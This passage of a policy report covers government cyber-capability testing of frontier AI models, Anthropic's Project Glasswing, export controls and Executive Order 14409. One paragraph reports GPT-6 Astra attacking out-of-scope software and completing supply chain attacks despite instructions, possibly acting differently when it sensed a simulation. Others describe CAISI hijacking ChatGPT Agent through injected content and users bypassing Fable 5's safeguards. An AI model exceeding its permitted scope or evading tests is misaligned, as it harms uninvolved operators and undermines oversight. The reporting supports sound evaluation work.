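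Developers also benefit from the testing. OpenAI says governments bring expertise in national security and in metrology, the science of measurement. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said testing helps the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks and builds trust in its systems, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI at the same time. A less public motive may have been to avoid stricter oversight, because the press had reported one day earlier that the administration was considering mandatory review before release. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement while fighting the government's decision to label it a supply chain risk, which suggests that the tests have some value to a developer beyond goodwill.

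### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023 and has had to keep making the tests harder. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. These tasks test single skills, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to combine dozens of steps across several machines.

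The institute therefore built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network and may process up to 100 million tokens. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

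A second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of industrial control equipment that waterworks and power stations use. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the test did not measure its skill with industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are not many. One way to see how much luck could matter is the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of true success rates that fit an observed result. For a success rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

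(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the middle of the interval is about 0.36 and the distance to either end about 0.25.

| Range | Model | Attempts finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
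| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own. The results on Cooling Tower, which the older version never finished, strengthen the case for a real improvement. The average number of steps completed is more informative than the count of finished runs because it includes partial progress. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

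These intervals account only for chance, not for the larger question of how closely the range resembles a real network. UK AISI says its early ranges lacked active defenders and many common security tools, and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

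The lack of defenders makes these ranges far too easy as a test of an attack on a large bank with a security team on duty all night. It matters much less for a utility whose only technician has gone home, since nobody there is watching for alarms either. The results are therefore probably a better guide to the risk for small operators than for large ones. The largest remaining difference is that a real attacker must first break into the network.

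### How fast the ability is growing

UK AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving. It takes a different set of shorter tasks, works out how long a human expert would need for each, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. The institute then fits a curve to the best model at each date to estimate how many months it takes for that length to double.

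In November 2025, the estimated doubling time for task length was eight months. By February 2026, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Task length grows almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8) and nearly sixfold at the later one (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and the institute said it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

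The estimate is fairly robust in some respects. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out. Data from the research organisation METR on software tasks, a related but broader category, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

But the tasks are almost too easy to measure the newest models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. It also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without this limit, the newest models succeed so often that the calculation no longer works. The exact number of months is therefore unreliable, but the ability is growing quickly under almost any assumption. The estimate also almost halved in three months, which makes it a poor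 basis for planning several years ahead.

### The range that was supposed to last

UK AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, addresses some of the objections to the earlier ones. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows networks for general business, administration and research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. It has stronger controls than The Last Ones, and the builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model starts without a password and must obtain the administrator's credentials for the research network.

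Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage this. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra finished 11 and that a technical fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Luck cannot explain much this time, since the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate of a model that finishes 12 out of 12 runs is 76% to 100%.

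The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models tested their own hypotheses about the network and built or repaired tools during the runs, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. The institute thinks a better set-up, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

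The test was also easier than its designers intended. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking in from outside. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI. One Windows feature that guards passwords was off because it did not work properly in the simulation. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and Zero Energy does not simulate the cloud services that most companies now use for logins and security. UK AISI plans to fix the router error and test models starting both outside and inside the network.

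Irregular, a private company that evaluates models, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily conflict with the previous finding, because the tests were different and a network with strong controls can still have a misconfigured router. Irregular also measured evasion, the ability to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, while the success rate for exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. If that pattern holds on real networks, an operator with staff monitoring its systems still has a good chance of catching this kind of attack.

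UK AISI has also begun to test whether models go beyond their instructions. In a simulated security exercise before GPT-6 Astra's release, the model attacked software outside the permitted scope and completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. A supply chain attack tampers with software that others will install, so it can harm an operator that nobody meant to target. OpenAI's filters for blocking such activity were turned off. The model may also have noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently, which the institute called the main limitation of the result.

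### What the results have changed

There is no public evidence that a test by CAISI or UK AISI has delayed the release of a model. The clearest example of a test that alarmed a developer is one of OpenAI's own. In August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on its preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The Zero Energy result resembles the second condition, at least in simulation, but UK AISI published it in December, when GPT-6 Astra was already in public use. UK AISI may have warned OpenAI privately before then, and an institute that relies on a company's goodwill has reasons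 not to disclose such a warning.

The tests have had more effect on safeguards. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new flaws that CAISI found. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking an AI agent through the material it reads, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers that the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says that its work with the two institutes led to fixes and stronger safeguards. The account comes from the company, but it is specific and not especially flattering, which makes it easier to believe. CAISI had early access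 to study how the product worked, but it carried out the attack on the version already released. The flaws endangered the product's users, so fixing them did little to protect infrastructure in general.

Governments have also used the findings in policy. After a serious AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Prime Minister Andy Burnham drew on UK AISI's research when he told a committee of MPs that AI needed international limits. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* mentions the institute's doubling times in connection with his appeal. It also describes a planned law that would toughen security rules for health, energy and water, and require providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The law would affect operators more directly than any test does, but the article doesn't suggest that the tests led to it.

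Advice is the most visible result of this testing for operators, and it reaches them more directly in Britain than in the United States. UK AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC tells organisations how to respond. After the April test, the institute urged organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs, and pointed them to the NCSC's certification scheme for basic security. The two bodies had also written a joint post on using AI to strengthen systems, investigate threats and automate parts of the response, which AISI introduces in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. Separate NCSC guidance asks organisations to work out which of their systems need to be on the internet and what outside software they depend on, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*.

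The Zero Energy result led to the strongest advice so far. On the same day, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Haigh stressed that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could get past a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

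Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his recommendations. Organisations should take systems off the internet where they can, monitor their systems continuously, and be able to isolate a compromised system while keeping essential services running. They should deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and take old systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them.

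Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new except the urgency. Large companies may be able to use that urgency to get money from their boards. But most organisations take weeks or months, far longer than the target of hours. A waterworks with a twenty-year-old pump controller could, and probably should, disconnect it from the internet, but the technician would then have to drive out whenever the pumps needed attention.

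## Project Glasswing: early access to a restricted model for selected defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, selected organisations would get it first, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic chose the participants itself, though it had discussed the model with American officials. By the end of June, the Commerce Secretary was approving the list of users.

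### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are based in the United States. One is a bank, and the rest make, host or secure technology that others use. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic was betting that fixes to shared code would help organisations beyond this group. If Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, every hospital and power company that installs the update benefits without using the model.

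The company said Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, where automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The developers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

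Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits to use the model. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups, of which $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

The published terms are fairly loose. Anthropic expected participants to search their own and open-source code, examine finished programs, secure their devices and stage test attacks on their own systems. Participants were to share lessons with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. Anthropic also monitors use. For the current version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

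On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, health care and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements first, and for most of them, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well these organisations fit the selection criterion.

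### An earlier attempt: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Government and developers had worked together on the same problem before, with government in charge. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams competed to build systems that combined language models with older analysis tools to find and fix flaws without human help. DARPA set the tasks and checked the results, and AI companies donated access to their models. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits, $50,000 for each of the seven teams.

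The organisers planted 63 artificial flaws in real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. Together the teams' systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier they had found 37% and patched 25%. Early press reports gave lower percentages for the final because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70. The final's figures combine the results of all seven teams, so they overstate how well any single system did. But they show how much the systems missed. No figure from Glasswing can show this, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains.

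The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they produced patches for 11 of the 12 in Java programs and for none of the six in C. The gap matters because much of the software inside operating systems and industrial equipment is written in C.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of each success, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these, so it is not necessarily the cost of fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. That is too high for a single system, because seven teams were working on the same flaws, but neither figure includes salaries or the $29.5 million in prizes.

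To accept a prize, finalists had to agree to release their systems (DARPA, 2024), and four released theirs on the day of the results. Anyone, including a small software maker, may use these systems but has to supply a model, whereas Glasswing gave far fewer people access to a much stronger model.

### From candidate flaws to patches

Anthropic counts the flaws that partners find in their own products separately from those it finds in open-source software. In its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The total is hard to check because Anthropic did not say who had confirmed it. It also did not say how many of the flaws the partners had fixed. It repeated the total on 2 June and gave no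 new one in its August update.

Partners appear to have fixed many vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes are public. A company fixing its own code also does not have to wait for someone outside the company to read a report.

Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the count as of 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) last updated it on 2 November.

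| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | Nobody but the model |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few of the May cases |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 | The same reviewers |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | Mixed: 3,225 of the November reports had no outside check |
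| Acknowledged by maintainers | not given in the update's text | 3,635 | The maintainers, by replying |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Anthropic, from fixes that maintainers released |

The flaws the model reports usually exist. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they had reviewed by November. That rate is somewhat generous, because it counts flaws already reported by others and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker cannot normally reach the code. Most of the reports sent to maintainers had not gone through this review. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings so that they could start sooner.

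By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, twice the share in May, but the number still unpatched had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low share in May: the usual 90 days for a fix had not passed, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the people who write the fixes were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period no longer explains much, because many of the reports are now older than that.

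Some of the published flaws affect infrastructure, and these matter more than most of the 37,966 candidates. The dashboard lists one in open62541, a library that industrial machines use to exchange data, and one in DHIS2, which health ministries use to manage health records and statistics. Another, in wolfSSL, encryption software found in billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website.

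### What outsiders could check

While a flaw is still confidential, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. When it later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text is unchanged. This proves what Anthropic knew at the time, but not that the flaw was serious.

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has compared these records with Anthropic's claims. In April, it found 40 public flaw records that credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one that named Glasswing. In June, it counted 27 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories.

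After Anthropic updated the ledger in late August, Garrity (2026) published the most thorough check, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, compared with 421 on the dashboard. He also found that Claude had overrated severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. This casts serious doubt on the early headlines about thousands of severe flaws, though the maintainers had rated only a small part of the total.

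Garrity also doubted the rate of confirmed flaws, because Anthropic had withdrawn more entries than it listed as fixed. That inference is weaker, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the description and computes a new hash, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Later evidence more strongly supports his suspicion that nobody was reviewing the records carefully. In November, three of Anthropic's totals fell, mainly because the company had found that many reported flaws duplicated its own earlier findings.

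### Which agencies could use it

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, moved in February to cut off Anthropic and make its contractors do the same. It labelled the company a supply chain risk. But by April the NSA, which is part of the department, was using Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One source said that use was spreading within the department while its lawyers argued in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Anthropic later reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

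Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but two sources told Axios on 21 April that the agency had no access to it. CAISI was reportedly testing the model at the time, and the Treasury and the national cyber director were both negotiating access for civilian agencies. It is unclear why CISA was behind. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". No public evidence links the delay to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

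The gap mattered to operators because many rely on CISA's advice about which threats to deal with first. By early July, a CISA team was running Mythos on federal source code in a pilot and had found several flaws, according to *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026). This work helps secure the government's own software, but it does not provide scanning for power companies or hospitals.

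### Three weeks of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing participants. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* explains that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with key safeguards removed. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It seems to have met that standard by making Fable 5 refuse a broad range of requests. The company acknowledged that many users found the restrictions excessive.

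Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing launch partner, and other companies warned the government that users could get around the restrictions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 12 June the administration ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality.

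Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details, that officials had described only a narrow way around the safeguards, and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without a workaround. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen under a law with clear and fair procedures. The technical claims are Anthropic's own, and the government did not publish its evidence.

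On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a group of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Quartz (2026) put the group at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, he lifted the controls on both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to actively look for and address security risks.

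Foreign defenders, who were few to begin with, fared worst. The June expansion was supposed to add more. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. Ten days later the order barred foreigners from using the newer model, including security staff at allied organisations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the first list of restored users was entirely American.

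The order did not name the older Mythos Preview, so foreign participants could probably keep using it. Anthropic's timeline for the Mythos models lists the return of Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" but gives no date for anyone else. In August the company said it was still working with the US government to widen access to Mythos through Glasswing. A European bank or grid operator that builds its security work around such a model could therefore lose it overnight because of a decision in Washington. Because Anthropic did not name the organisations it added, the public cannot tell which foreign banks and utilities lost access.

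### How long the head start lasted

The head start from staged access protects systems from a flaw only if operators install the fix before attackers have a similar model. If defenders have only found the flaw by then, attackers will soon be able to find it too.

In good cases, the time was long enough. Anthropic said in May that severe open-source flaws took two weeks on average to patch, although it could only have measured flaws that already had a patch. By Verizon's and Moody's estimates, organisations then take a median of 43 to 87 days to install fixes. Patching and installation together take roughly two to three and a half months, not counting review. A typical organisation could have fixed a flaw that Mythos Preview found in early April by some time between early June and late July.

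Closed rival models arrived sooner than that. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched the April version of Mythos Preview in UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. SecurityWeek reported that by late July Anthropic itself was selling Claude Opus 5, which lets any customer search source code for flaws but blocks requests to write attacks. These models have safeguards and their makers watch for abuse, so releasing them did not give attackers everything that Glasswing participants had.

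The greater danger comes from models that anyone can download and run unobserved. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. Counting from April, they would reach the level of Mythos Preview earlier, between August and November 2026. This is only a projection, since Mythos Preview was never on general sale and the gap could have widened.

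By this estimate, the head start was over or nearly over when Anthropic counted 629 patches in November. Hundreds of flaws in important software had been fixed, along with an unknown and probably larger number in the partners' own products, but roughly seven in eight of the reported open-source flaws had no known patch. Others also appear to be finding the same flaws, since Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Criminals could likewise find a flaw while it waits in a queue.

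Glasswing was still better than releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April with weak safeguards. It gave defenders some months, and the largest software makers appear to have used them well. But a longer delay would have helped open-source projects only if more people had been available to write the fixes. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund to support such work, but the fund consists of Claude credits, and many maintainers lack time more than tools.

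### Complaints about the arrangement

Security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust figures it would not explain. His complaint about the figures is sound, as VulnCheck's checks show, but he was too dismissive of the model. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, compared with 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 66.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to the personal blog jcmunera. This lead was real, but competitors close such leads within months.

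Anthropic has answered the charge that the restriction was marketing by saying it had no safeguards strong enough for a public release. Its actions are consistent with that, since it gave up two months of general sales of its best model. But the restriction also helped its business by drawing a lot of attention and introducing some of the world's largest companies to a product they would later pay for. The $100 million in credits cost Anthropic less than that amount, because the credits were for its own service at a price it had set.

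A more lasting problem is the developers' power to choose who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help to decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it, and an operator that Anthropic turns down has nowhere to appeal. Anthropic acknowledged from the start that an independent body of public and private organisations might be better placed to run this work. No such body had taken over by October, when Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its own Cyber Verification Program, under which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. An open application is fairer than an invitation, but Anthropic still makes the decision. The events of June suggest that letting government choose would not in itself make the process more open or predictable.

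Critics also object that large firms got access first. Anthropic replies that fixing widely shared code protects the billions of people who depend on it. This is a good argument for starting with Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but it is less convincing as a rule for choosing operators, because a threshold of 100 million people excludes nearly every water utility and hospital.

In August, Anthropic began to offer a way round this. It said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it would build the model into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. Users of these products would receive a suggested patch or an alert but could not ask the model for anything else, so Anthropic would not have to vet each customer. Anthropic also let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. The price has since fallen to about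 a third of what Anthropic first announced, with Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

A technician at a small waterworks has no source code to scan if he bought his remote-access program from another company. Glasswing helps him if the program's maker, or the author of an open-source component in it, received a vulnerability report and acted on it.

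## Executive Order 14409: a voluntary route from developer to government to trusted partners

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Section 3 describes a voluntary process in which a developer releases a model with strong hacking abilities first to the government, then to a group of trusted partners, and then to everyone else. Glasswing also gave selected defenders access before the public, but Anthropic chose them. The order gives the government a formal role in choosing who gets early access, though it cannot require developers to take part. The White House says officials met the 1 August deadline for writing the detailed rules, but it has not published them.

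### What section 3 provides

The order's text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days for two tasks. They had to develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

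1. ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. choose those partners together with the government, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge rather than a civilian body such as NIST. NIST helps design the benchmark, but the order does not require the NSA's director to consult it about designations, even though its unit CAISI already tests unreleased models.

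The NSA knows well how states attack networks, so it is well qualified to judge a model's skill. But it is also an intelligence agency that can use unknown flaws for its own purposes, and the order leaves the limits on use and disclosure to the framework. The public therefore cannot tell whether the NSA may use the 30 days to look for flaws to exploit.

The threshold is classified too. Officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A developer may need staff with security clearances to discuss its own model's result. A bank or utility that buys access to a model cannot look up whether that model is covered.

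Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a licence without a statute, and the order names none. This disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers unchanged. Officials can therefore still look for another law that lets them stop a release, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

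The order does not say what should happen if a test goes badly, or what "access" means. Letting officials query a model on the developer's computers would expose much less than handing over a copy. As Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes, the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A company left off the list could not rely on the order in court, because section 5 also says that it creates no enforceable rights.

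### When the 30 days end

The order's 30-day period runs until a model goes to other trusted partners, which happens before its public release. Some press reports instead tied the period to the public release. Forlini (2026), for example, wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that developers have up to 30 days to submit models before releasing them to the public. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, correctly describe the sequence as government access, then a narrow release to partners, then a broad release.

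Suppose that the NSA has already designated a model as covered, and that the developer allows the full 30 days.

| Date | Under the order's text | If the 30 days ran to public release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Government gets access | Government gets access |
| 31 March | Trusted partners get access | Public release |
| 30 April | Public release, if the developer gives partners 30 days | Model already public for a month |

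The order does not set a length for the partners' stage, so 30 April is only an example. A developer could release the model to everyone on 1 April or limit it to partners for a year. The government's stage can also be shorter than 30 days, because the order sets a maximum but no minimum. The order also does not limit how long the NSA may take to decide whether a model is covered, which could add weeks before 1 March.

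The partners' stage matters most for infrastructure because it is when defenders outside government can use the model. Suppose a partner finds a flaw in a utility's remote-access program on its first day of access, 31 March. If the program's maker needs two weeks, the average Anthropic gave for severe open-source flaws, a patch comes out on 14 April. Half of the organisations that need the patch would have installed it by 27 May at Verizon's median of 43 days, or by 10 July at Moody's 87 days. In either case, the public would have had the model since April, though probably with safeguards against this kind of use.

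If government testers had found the same flaw on 1 March and told the maker at once, those dates would move to 27 April and 10 June. On the faster estimate, that would be just early enough. Whether the government passes on what it finds during its 30 days could therefore matter as much to a waterworks as how long the period lasts.

### The cancelled signing in May

Trump nearly signed the order twelve days earlier. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon, then cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in the Lawfare article *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had telephoned the president on the morning of the planned ceremony without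 telling other officials. Sacks reportedly relayed industry worries that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement in practice and slow American companies in their race with China. Trump told reporters that he had disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead.

The order's wording barely changed before 2 June, but the maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the signed order as narrower than the one Trump had postponed, while an editor's note to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), on Lawfare, calls it nearly identical to the draft that Politico published on 22 May. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for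 the lobbying firm, called the shorter period a minor win for the tech industry and said that the rest, including parts that companies had complained about, stayed much the same.

The shorter period considerably reduced the possible delay. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered and had used the full period, the government would have been reviewing about six models at any time under a 90-day limit and about two under a 30-day limit. The shorter limit gives testers less time for each model, but they are less likely to have to test several at once.

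Cutting the period did not address Sacks's other reported worry, that voluntary review would turn into licensing. The draft he objected to already contained the clause against licensing.

### Two releases before the framework existed

Officials intervened in two major releases before the framework was complete. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the order came in a private letter from the department's export control bureau, apparently after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called about a way around the model's safeguards.

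The legal basis looks weak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export control rules have to be stretched to cover what the department did. Those rules can cover the release of controlled technology to a foreigner, but being able to get outputs that a model has not yet produced doesn't obviously count as a release. The department might instead have listed the models as controlled items, but the category that would have covered a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) belonged to a Biden-era rule that the department had withdrawn in May 2025.

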